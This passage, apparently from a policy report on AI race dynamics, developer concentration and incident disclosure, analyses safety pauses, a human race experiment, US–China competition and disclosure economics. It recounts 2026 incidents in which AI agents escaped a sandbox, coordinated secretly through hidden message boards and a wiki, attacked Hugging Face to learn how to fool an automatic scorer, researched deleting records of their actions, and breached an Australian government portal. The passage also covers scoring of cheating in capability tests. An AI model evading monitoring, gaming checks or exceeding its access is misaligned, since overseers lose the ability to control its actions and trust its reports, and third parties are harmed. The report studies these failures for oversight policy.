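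Neither delay tested that force very hard. OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release on 1 September, 25 days after raising the alarm. Its new monitoring may be a bigger sacrifice than the pauses, because for as long as it runs, it uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of that used by the inference (the running of models) it monitors. OpenAI has also promised to slow or stop if continuing would pose an unacceptable risk. The passage containing this promise makes no exception for cases where rivals are careless, but it lets OpenAI decide which risks are unacceptable.

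It would be good evidence of weak race pressure if a developer stopped for months, with no public incident prompting it, while a rival was about to overtake it. No developer did this in 2026. The pauses that did happen show that a frontier developer can stop for a few weeks and stay at the frontier, which makes it harder for any of them to claim that competition leaves no room for caution.

### An experiment with human players

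An experiment can separate the effects of competition from those of publicity, but with volunteers in place of executives. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people in 172 pairs. They recruited them online and asked each to run a company racing one competitor to "technological supremacy".

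In every round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward one step, while Unsafe moved it one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

A winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

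Over an average race of nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe could each expect 59 units. Two who always chose Unsafe could each expect about 61 if the maximum risk was 10%, but only 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%. Racing was therefore sensible for a pair in the low-risk group, but it more than halved the expected payoff in the other two.

Participants responded to the level of risk much less than one would expect. They chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% in both the 60% and 90% groups. Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people facing a 90% risk would be more careful than those facing 60%, but the difference was negligible, at 0.03 standard deviations. They had also predicted that people's attitudes to risk, measured by a choice of gambles before the race, would affect how often they played Unsafe, but found no significant effect.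 They added the 10% group after seeing the early results. It differed from the other two by about a third of a standard deviation, a small to moderate effect.

The rival's previous choice mattered more. In one of the main regressions, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had chosen it, enough to raise a 50% chance to 70%. But in the analysis planned in advance, which allows for lasting differences between pairs, the odds rose by only about a third, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

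The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker still. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for each step they were behind in one version of the analysis. In another version, the increase was slightly smaller and not statistically significant. When a player had just chosen Unsafe and their rival Safe, the estimated pattern was reversed, with more risk-taking by players who were ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their predictions had failed, and they warn against treating them as causal.

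The tendency to copy a rival's last move is a tentative result, but the most useful one, because it resembles developers' written policies. Under its appendix, Anthropic matches careful competitors but does not promise to wait for careless ones. Fernández Domingos and Han simulated a similar strategy, in which a player starts Safe and then copies the rival. When the maximum risk was 90%, this strategy did better than always playing Safe or always playing Unsafe. But copying spreads carelessness as readily as caution, so the outcome depends a lot on who moves first.

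The experiment can't show whether more developers would make the race worse, because every participant had exactly one rival. A setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm careful developers too. People might take fewer risks if they knew they could harm others, or more if they thought somebody else would cause the disaster anyway.

### Washington and Beijing

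American officials have said that they are racing China, and *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) collects their statements. Soon after taking office, President Trump rescinded his predecessor's order requiring basic safety reporting from AI companies. The White House later titled its AI plan "Winning the Race". Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment. Vice President Vance worried that a pause for safety could leave Americans enslaved to Chinese AI. Leading Democrats have used similar language about falling behind.

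When OpenAI paused in September, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He said other countries wanted to stop American progress because America was leading China by a lot, according to the Los Angeles Times. Davidson and Hadshar instead assume that a country with a bigger lead has less reason to hurry. If Trump's view is typical, a longer lead might not make a country more cautious, and an important argument for a merged American project would fail.

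The US government's actions have been less consistent than its rhetoric. It refuses a general slowdown, but in June it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. In the week before his remark about brakes, Trump also agreed with Xi Jinping to share information on AI dangers. Washington seems willing to stop a particular model it considers dangerous, as long as the industry as a whole doesn't slow down.

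Export controls on chips show the same mixture. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, and it tightened the rules a year later. The controls probably help explain why Chinese companies own so little of the world's leading AI computing power. In December 2025, however, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. The H200 was a generation behind Nvidia's best but still far better than the chips it had been allowed to sell there. The decision suggests that the US government did not believe either country was about to win the AI race decisively.

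China has also pursued aims other than speed. Since August 2023 it has required companies to put many public generative AI services through a security assessment and register them with the authorities. These rules largely concern politically sensitive content, so they give little evidence of how China would handle a dangerous capability. But they weaken the claim that any American safety rule would let an unregulated competitor win.

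Chinese developers seem to take much of their direction from American ones. Arbel and Tokson give the example of o1, the first OpenAI model to work through a problem at length before answering. Researchers had long suspected that this would help, but its release in September 2024 proved that it worked at scale. OpenAI revealed little about its methods, yet DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later.

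Some developers also appear to copy their rivals more directly. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its models through more than 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That count comes from Anthropic itself, which competes with these companies and wants a crackdown on distillation. But DeepSeek's V3 model has also repeatedly identified itself as ChatGPT, as would be expected if its training data included a lot of ChatGPT's output. Meta, in turn, reportedly set up teams to reverse-engineer DeepSeek's techniques after R1 came out.

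This evidence supports the idea that an American slowdown would also slow China, but it can't show by how much. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the leaders even as their share of the best chips has fallen, probably through a mix of imitation and their own efficiency. If American developers stopped releasing better models, Chinese developers would lose only the gains from imitation.

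### Whether there is a race at all

Law professors Arbel and Tokson think "race" is the wrong word for AI competition. The space race had a finish line on the Moon, they argue, but military AI is a continuing accumulation of capabilities, and a country could turn a temporary lead into a permanent victory only by conquering or disabling its rival. AI knowledge also leaks through publications, products, staff and spies, so a leader that speeds up often speeds up its followers too. A commercial lead wouldn't last either, because customers can switch models easily and don't always want the most capable one.

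Arbel and Tokson expect the race metaphor to do harm by becoming self-fulfilling. If American officials invest as though they were in a race, Chinese officials see a threat and invest more, which the Americans then take as proof that the race is real. Companies can also use the metaphor as an excuse to neglect safety. Without it, Arbel and Tokson believe, developers would still compete but would have more time for testing, which they would do at least to avoid being sued.

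Competition in AI could have something close to a finish line, because if a system can improve itself, a small lead might grow into one that nobody can close. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns instead, since each further gain has so far required much more computation, and chips and electricity would limit even a self-improving system. They may well be right, but they also accept that superintelligence could bring enormous strategic advantages, and a government could rush to develop it without being certain of those advantages.

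*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) accepts that the race is real but argues that winning it may not protect the winner. Building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely, so officials unwilling to fall behind might accept a chance of 10% or more of losing control of it. If several powers did this at once, the least cautious could determine the outcome for everyone. Racing would also encourage secrecy and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research.

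Race pressure doesn't depend on a finish line either. Anthropic changed its policy because it expected rivals to move ahead without strong protections, and it would have had the same worry in a contest that never ends. Arbel and Tokson's own theory implies that the pressure is real wherever powerful people believe in the race. Their case is much stronger as advice to governments, which can still choose how to describe the contest, than as a description of how companies behave.

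The point about leaks matters most in practice because, if Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, an American slowdown would give away less of the lead than officials fear. The earlier calculation that the Americans could gain only about four months would then be too pessimistic. R1 suggests a limit to this argument. Once o1 had shown that long reasoning worked, competition shifted from computing power towards algorithms, where Chinese developers could make advances of their own. They already know about that method and could keep improving it for some time with nobody ahead to copy.

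## What developers know and what outsiders can verify

A rival can learn a lot about a new model by using it, but not what happened in the tests and training runs before its release. The developer keeps the records of these, and outsiders see only what it publishes from them, mainly blog posts, benchmark scores and system cards (also called model cards).

| What the developer holds | What it publishes from this | What an outsider can check |
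|---|---|---|
| Results of every safety test, including repeated and abandoned ones | A system card | How the released model behaves, but not which results the developer left out |
| Benchmark runs and the software settings behind them | A score | The score, if an independent body can repeat the test |
| Transcripts of training and test runs, often with the model's written reasoning | An account of an incident | Traces that the model left on other people's systems |
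| Security alerts, and who decided what to do about them | A timeline | Almost nothing |
| Records of how its own staff use the model | A figure for how much work the model does | Almost nothing |

Researchers at Stanford and other universities use the Foundation Model Transparency Index to score how much information AI developers publish. In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged 41 points out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and xAI 14. The researchers had changed many of their questions, which may explain part of the fall. But the three companies that have led Epoch AI's index all scored below 50, and even a high score would not show that anyone had confirmed what a company published.

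The companies' safety policies have gaps too. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) combines published frameworks, system cards and laws into a description of how a typical frontier developer controls the AI agents it uses internally, and finds about 50 omissions or inconsistencies in it. The public documents describe sandboxes and monitoring in some detail, but they don't name anyone responsible for setting access policy, assessing catastrophic risk, pausing a model or reporting incidents. They name someone who may expand a model's deployment but no one who may reduce it.

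A company may have such people without saying so, and the composite doesn't describe any one developer. But OpenAI does seem to have had this gap. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, the company promised to clarify who may pause a run, isolate systems and notify the people affected.

### Why silence is hard to interpret

According to an old argument in economics, secrecy should be self-defeating. In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), Paul Milgrom considered a seller who knows how good a product is and can prove it or stay silent, but can't lie.

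Suppose a safety test gives each model a score of 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90, all equally common, and every developer has run it. If nobody published, outsiders would assume the average, 50, so developers with 70 or 90 would do better to publish. The remaining models average 30, so developers with 50 publish as well. That leaves an average of 20, so developers with 30 publish too. Only developers with a score of 10 stay silent, and outsiders can infer their score from their silence.

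Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that this breaks down if outsiders can't tell whether the seller has any information. Suppose that 25 of 100 models are untested and would have scored 50 on average, while 15 models have each of the five scores. Developers with 50 or more still publish. But the silent group now includes the untested models, which keep its average at about 34:

(25 × 50 + 15 × 30 + 15 × 10) / 55 ≈ 34

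A developer with a score of 30 now looks slightly better if it says nothing, and a developer with a score of 10 looks much better. Of the 55 silent developers, 30 are hiding a bad result, but outsiders can't tell which. As a result, outsiders also assume that honest developers that never ran the test would score 34 instead of 50.

If someone could confirm which tests a developer had run, outsiders could again treat silence about any of them as a bad sign, even without seeing the results.

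Incidents are harder for outsiders to find out about than test results. Outsiders know that a developer ought to test a new model for hacking skills, so they can at least ask for the result. But they have no reason to ask whether one of the developer's agents broke into a particular website.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which agents have to exploit known software flaws, when its agents attacked Hugging Face. They were supposed to work separately and without the internet. But they shared access to Artifactory, a store of software packages inside OpenAI, and learned to leave one another messages there. The 37-page technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August gives these dates:

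| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet | Around this time, one internal team saw agents using the message board and getting forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network | On-call staff traced this to ExploitGym and the message board, and advised that the run didn't need to stop |
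| 5 July | Artifactory had failed, and responders found that somebody had taken administrator control of it | The responders, although their leaders didn't grasp the importance of the agents' messages |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations | |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion | The public, but not who was responsible |
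| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion had affected its data | |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible | Everybody |

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July so that Hugging Face could replace the stolen credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, and its own investigation had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) calls this his favourite detail. OpenAI has some of the world's best AI, but it needed Hugging Face's records to confirm what its own agents had done.

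Some OpenAI staff had the information much earlier, but it didn't reach the people who needed it. One team had seen the forbidden internet access almost eight weeks before 20 July. The on-call staff knew about the message board in June, yet according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling the July response didn't understand what colleagues had seen in May. This is a problem for any law that requires a developer to report what it knows, because a company can truthfully say that its managers were unaware of something its engineers had seen.

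Almost everything in the table about OpenAI's internal decisions comes from OpenAI. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's report leaves out the prompt it gave the agents and contains no code. Hugging Face's report, published four weeks earlier, is slightly shorter but includes specific lines of code and evidence from its systems.

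### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI also invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. Their 91-page report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), came out on the same day as OpenAI's. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack.

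Wijk and his colleagues also found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the answers to the test. This corrected the usual explanation, reported by Fortune (2026) in late July, that the agents had been looking for the answers in Hugging Face's datasets. The agents wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked and fool it. Many of them researched how to falsify or delete records of their own actions. An investigator with only OpenAI's first announcement could not have discovered any of this.

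The investigators got better evidence by asking for it. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. When they pointed out what was missing, it invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. They learned only on this third visit that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of the agents' project, was the name of an agent.

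They spent six days at OpenAI, but the terms limited them to seven agreed questions about the agents' behaviour, one of which OpenAI had added. The agreement left out whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. It also left out OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned repairs, so nobody independent examined why staff let the run continue on 27 June.

According to The Decoder, METR thinks that to investigate thoroughly, investigators must be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. At OpenAI the investigators got the transcripts and talked at length with nine researchers. They couldn't run the internal model that had led the attack, because OpenAI had locked it away.

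OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, and it let them quote the agents' reasoning word for word only 30 times. In return, the investigators could state on the front page whether OpenAI had removed anything important without letting them disclose the removal. They wrote that it hadn't. This statement is useful because readers who can't see the missing material at least have an outsider's word on whether it matters.

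Another weakness was that the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse the many transcripts that were far too long for a person to read. They saw no sign that its analyses were deliberately misleading, but they couldn't rule that out.

### An incident that OpenAI kept quiet

OpenAI began to speak openly about the Hugging Face incident after the victim had gone public. Earlier in the year, OpenAI's agents had used DSEwiki, a nearly abandoned German website for software developers, as a message board. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the company stayed quiet about this for weeks.

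Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts on the wiki, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They reconstructed the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). They published their findings on 4 September, and the next day OpenAI acknowledged the incident and promised a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour.

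Outsiders could prove this one because a wiki keeps a public record of every change. Most websites don't.

### The Medicare portal

While searching old runs after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI discovered that its agent had breached an Australian government website on 18 June (or early on 19 June in Australia). The agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it turned to a Medicare statistics portal run by the agency Services Australia. It got the server to carry out its instructions and read parts of the server's internal files and settings.

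Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the delays from almost 100 pages of messages that the Australian government released in November. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. It waited another 29 days, until 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, to email an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public.

Nobody at the agency noticed the email for almost 36 hours. Services Australia confirmed the flaw on 15 September, told the country's digital intelligence agency and took the portal offline that evening. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it on 19 September, exactly three months after the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese informed the public later that month.

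Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said OpenAI had waited because it wanted more of the facts, and had since learned to notify people even with partial information. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he added that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and so had wanted to contact technical people. He also said OpenAI had told the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours. The explanation is believable, but OpenAI had no deadline to meet, and without one a company can keep putting off notification because there are always more facts to gather.

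The victim also saw some advantage in secrecy. On 18 September the security chief of Services Australia wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach unless both agreed. The minister's staff had worried that the company might announce it before the government was ready. So requiring developers to tell the victim won't necessarily inform the public.

Kwon agreed at the hearing that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI hadn't sent its email. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the company had by then informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents. It was spending over $500,000 a day and using about 7,000 GPUs to search 50 petabytes of records, which nobody outside the company could have done.

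At the same hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said his company had found no similar breach of Australian government systems, "and we have looked". The example of the 100 models includes no such statement that anyone had searched. Because Anthropic says it searched, its failure to find a breach is some evidence that there wasn't one, but outsiders have only the company's word that the search was thorough.

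Both companies told the committee that they would welcome mandatory reporting. If a law had required OpenAI to notify Services Australia within five days of discovering the breach, the email would have arrived by 17 August, more than three weeks earlier than it did. The law would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the breach. A deadline that starts at discovery also gives developers a reason not to search their old records. A better law would require them to search and let an outsider check how they searched.

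### One body of evidence, several claims

An evaluator with access to the evidence still has to decide how to interpret it. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Its figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated.

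A model's measured success rate depends on how testers score cheating. In an invented example, a model attempts a long task 100 times, succeeding honestly 40 times, cheating 30 times and failing 30 times. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% (40 out of 70) if the tester leaves out the attempts with cheating, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The same behavior puts the model below 50% under the first rule and above it under the other two. If success falls slowly as tasks get longer, a difference of this size can change the time horizon greatly.

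The low figure is the better guide for an employer who wants the work done properly. Someone worried about rogue agents might pay more attention to the high one, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to cheat on a test. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the two higher figures mainly show that the test lacks hard enough problems.

The dispute over GPT-6 Astra concerns the software used to connect it to ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, found that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software it uses to compare models and 99.9% with software that included OpenAI's own features for managing what information the model keeps available during a long task.

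The standard score gives a fairer comparison with rival models, while the other may be closer to what customers using OpenAI's features will get. OpenAI declared that Astra had saturated the test, but only the second score, 99.9%, supports that. This is still the healthiest of the three disputes, because an outside body ran the test both ways and published both results on the same day. If OpenAI had run the test alone, the public might have heard only about the higher score.

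Anthropic's claim about its own research is the hardest to check. The company said in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. It acknowledged that its own models made the ratings. Goel and colleagues found that models give higher marks to models that make similar mistakes, which is a reason for caution, although Anthropic's models were judging who led a piece of work, not whether an answer was right.

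To check the 26% figure, an outsider would need to know what Anthropic counted as a piece of work, what "leads" meant in practice and how often people agreed with the ratings. The reported rise is so large that some increase seems very likely, but the 26% could be far off. The figure matters because Amodei's case for slowing down relies partly on how quickly AI is taking over AI research.

### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to play down

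An AI developer has reasons to play down the dangers of its products, since a bad test result can delay a release, bring in regulators or help somebody sue. It may also gain by exaggerating the dangers, because a frightening result can help it sell the model or win rules that burden smaller rivals.

Both motives can affect the same number. If Claude leads a quarter of Anthropic's research, that is alarming evidence of how soon AI might improve itself, and it is also good advertising for a company preparing to sell shares. Anthropic may have made the estimate in good faith, but a reader can't correct for bias by assuming the truth is slightly worse or better than the company says.

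This is another problem for Milgrom's argument, which depends on outsiders knowing what the seller wants them to believe. If a developer might want to appear either safe or powerful, its silence about a hacking test could mean that the model did alarmingly well or disappointingly badly. Independent testing is useful in both cases because it can show whether the developer has exaggerated or hidden something.

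### Who may look and who may publish

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit embedded evaluators, who would see more than any other outsider. An evaluator with access to security alerts could have read the 27 June warning on the day it arrived and asked why the run was continuing. Embedded evaluators could also confirm which tests a developer had carried out, which outsiders need to know to interpret the developer's silence.

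An evaluator with full access may still be able to publish very little. The Hugging Face investigators needed OpenAI's agreement to release anything that wasn't already public, and the auditors under the White House accord report to a committee of the company's own board. The evaluator's contract should therefore specify what happens if the company objects to publication. At a minimum, it should let the evaluator tell a regulator about a serious danger without the company's permission, and tell the public when the company has removed something important.

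State lawmakers have tried to replace such private agreements with law. Illinois's SB 315 relies on outside audits of frontier developers. Unlike a voluntary promise, such a law can ensure that audits take place. How much the public learns will depend on who chooses the auditor, whether the auditor sees raw transcripts or only the developer's summaries, and who can read the findings.

Under California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, the state's attorney general would approve private bodies to certify AI models, and a developer with a certificate would get some protection from lawsuits over injuries. This would give developers a strong reason to open their records to a certifier, but also a reason to look for the most lenient one. Victims might find it harder to get those records through a lawsuit.

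Under the 2025 version of California's AB 1405, AI auditors would enrol with a state agency, which would publish information about them and take reports of misconduct. That might help expose an auditor who approves everything, but it wouldn't give auditors any right to see a developer's evidence.

The European Commission has much stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access that can extend to the source code. It can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer can't choose who inspects it or refuse access. But the Commission must protect trade secrets, so the public may see only a summary.

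It is less clear whether these powers would have helped last summer. The rules apply mainly to models a company puts on the EU market, and the model that led the attack on Hugging Face was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice, which sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that agents filling a wiki with messages fit neither category cleanly. Agents secretly coordinating on a public website are an important warning even if nobody gets hurt, so a reporting rule based on harm will miss some of the most useful evidence.

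### Few developers and few inspectors

Having few developers makes inspection cheaper. Three investigators needed six days at OpenAI and about $400,000 of computing to study roughly one week of activity. The computing cost less than OpenAI was spending each day on its own search. At that price, a regulator could afford a permanent team inside each of three companies.

Because there are so few frontier developers, inspectors also depend on them. An evaluator whom OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all stop inviting has no frontier developer left to evaluate. METR relies on good relations with developers, and Wijk and colleagues write that while drafting their report they were aware it might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They say this affected some of their judgment calls, though they stand by their conclusions. They took no payment from OpenAI, the company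 they were investigating, but it did give them the $400,000 of computing.

Even careful investigators have to consider whether a developer will invite them back, though none of this suggests that these investigators hid anything. Less scrupulous ones might let that concern influence them more. A legal right of entry would remove most of this pressure.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, suggests that an insurer could inspect developers. Governments would require insurance against catastrophic accidents, under rules that lead to a single specialised insurer for the few major developers. The insurer would have good reason to inspect closely, because it would pay for accidents caused by risks it missed, and it could refuse to cover a developer that wouldn't open its records. Trout would prefer a mutual, which its policyholders own, but then the developers would own their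 inspector. The worst catastrophes would also cost more than any insurer could pay. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so he has an interest in the proposal.

No official inspector discovered any of the summer's three incidents. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion into its own systems, volunteers found the messages on the wiki, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach in its own records. Outsiders could make the first two discoveries because the agents had left traces on computers that OpenAI didn't control. If a similar failure stays inside a developer's network, only the developer's staff and any outsiders given access by the developer or by law can report it.

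## Why the net effect is hard to judge

To name the best number of AI developers, we would need to know how often each company's systems would fail with one rival fewer or five more, and how many days of broken hospital software are as bad as one stolen model. Inspectors who could read every record at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would learn how often each company's systems had failed, but they could not learn either of these things from the records.

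### Two harms in one sum

An invented example shows how much the answer depends on the inputs. Suppose each developer has a 5% chance per year of losing control of a dangerous capability through theft, a careless release or a model that escapes its tests. As in the earlier example of published or stolen weights, three developers with independent risks have a 14.3% chance per year of at least one loss.

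The other harm is a failure that stops most AI use at once. In the earlier invented example of AI suppliers, the chance of this was 10% with one supplier and 5.7% with three that share a component. Going from one developer to three therefore raises the chance of a loss of control by 9.3 percentage points and lowers the chance of a widespread failure by 4.3 points. Three developers are better than one only if a widespread failure is more than 9.3/4.3, or about 2.2, times as bad as a loss of control.

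Small changes to the example move that threshold a lot. In every row below, a single developer has a 10% chance of a widespread failure.

| Version of the example (invented figures) | Loss of control, one developer | At least one loss of control, three developers | Most use fails, three developers | Three are better if a widespread failure is worse by a factor of more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
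| Basic case | 5% | 14.3% | 5.7% | 2.2 |
| Racing raises each rival's chance of a loss to 8% | 5% | 22.1% | 5.7% | 4.0 |
| The three share no component | 5% | 14.3% | 2.8% | 1.3 |
| Half of each developer's 5% comes from a cause they share | 5% | 9.8% | 5.7% | 1.1 |
| Every developer's chance of a loss is 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 5.7% | 0.2 |

In the fourth row, shared weaknesses lower the chance of at least one loss of control in any given year. If one careless contractor causes all three developers to lose control in the same year, the losses fall in fewer years than if they happened separately. Shared weaknesses usually count against having several developers, and they do make widespread outages more likely. The example does not account for whether three losses at once are worse than one.

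The basic case is also slightly unfair to the three developers because it assumes that a single developer would not use the component they share. If it did, its chance of a widespread failure would be 12.7% and the threshold would fall to 1.3. If rivals kept each other careful enough to cut each one's chance of losing control from 5% to 1.7%, three developers would be no worse on loss of control and better on outages, so there would be no trade-off between the two harms.

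People's estimates of the size of the harms vary far more than these thresholds do. Even if both do the arithmetic correctly, someone who thinks a loss of control could end civilisation will prefer one developer in every row, while someone who thinks a widespread failure would be five times as bad will prefer three.

The example also leaves out abuse of power, the harm that led Davidson and Hadshar to judge a single project probably worse than several. If a sole developer had a 5% chance per year of abusing its position, three rivals had none, and such abuse was as bad as a loss of control, the threshold in the basic case would drop from 2.2 to 1. This extra assumption, which nobody can check, affects the result about as much as removing the shared component does.

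### One history and nothing to compare it with

The net effect of concentration can't be observed directly, and it is hard to infer from recent events because several things changed at once. The OECD's count of language-model developers rose about fivefold between early 2024 and early 2026. In the same years, models became able to take over simulated company networks, the largest technology firms spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and equipment, and the European Union passed its AI Act. A run of break-ins followed in 2026.

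The newcomers probably didn't cause the break-ins, since the models involved came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which were all building large models in 2023. The obvious explanation is that agents became more capable. But competition may have led the companies to rush their testing of those agents, and nobody can observe what would have happened in 2026 if OpenAI had had no rivals.

Economists who study banks have the same difficulty. *Once Upon a Time in the Banking Sector* (2019), a post on the New York Federal Reserve's Liberty Street Economics blog, explains why fast lending growth in a place with many banks doesn't show that the number of banks caused it. A thriving local economy attracts new banks and also makes people want to borrow, so lending might have grown just as fast with fewer banks. Excitement about AI could similarly bring in new developers and make existing ones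 rush. Haste would then rise with the number of developers even if neither affected the other.

The ideal test would take many identical markets and make it harder for new firms to enter randomly chosen ones. But frontier AI has one world market, three companies have led it, and a catastrophe in one country could spread to others.

Incident counts don't help much, because they include only incidents that somebody discovers and discloses. Suppose developers have 20 incidents one year and disclose four, then have ten the next year and disclose eight. The published count would double even though the true number had halved. Something like this may have happened in 2026, when Anthropic found its break-ins from April only because OpenAI's announcement in July prompted it to search. If one company's disclosure makes its rivals check their own records, an industry with more developers could report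 more incidents than a concentrated one even if it had fewer.

Companies' general statements about AI risks are no better as evidence. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies for any mention of 24 AI risks. Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged none of them. Almost no company acknowledged racing between developers or the concentration of power. Among companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85% mentioned discrimination but only 15% mentioned misalignment. The sample leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which weren't listed, and a company may manage a risk without writing about it. Still, annual reports contain almost nothing that outsiders could use to measure race pressure.

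The worst harms present a different problem because they haven't happened. Saeri and colleagues point out that many AI risks have no base rate (no record of how often they occur), and that AI changes so quickly that past incidents are a poor guide to future ones.

The lack of a catastrophe so far is only weak evidence that the risk is low. Three companies led the frontier for about three and a half years from March 2023, which makes roughly ten developer-years without a catastrophe that killed large numbers of people. If each company had a 5% chance of causing one in any year, the chance of ten developer-years without one would be 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. If the annual chance were 0.5%, it would be 95%. The record therefore favours the lower figure by only about 1.6 to 1, even though this tenfold difference moves the threshold in the example from 2.2 to 0.2. Most of those years also involved models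 much weaker than today's, so they may be almost no guide to the next ten.

Whether "clean" is the right word depends on how loss of control is defined. Someone who counts the attack on Hugging Face as a loss of control will say that OpenAI has already had one. Models of the race don't provide the missing evidence either. For instance, Gan's probabilities of catastrophe are inputs to a scenario, not measurements.

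### What 272 experts thought

Without a record to consult, researchers can ask people who study the subject. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see how the others answered and why, and may then change their answers. Anonymity should keep them from simply deferring to the most famous participants. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

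For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this for two futures, one of "business as usual" and one in which companies and governments make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. A harm counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost at least $100 billion, or did comparable damage to rights or democracy, such as making authoritarian rule permanent. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so 68 rated competitive dynamics and 80 rated the concentration of power.

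| Risk | Average severity, from 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual (95% interval) | Same, with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics: developers or states race and release unsafe systems | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| Concentration of power and resources in those who control powerful AI | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
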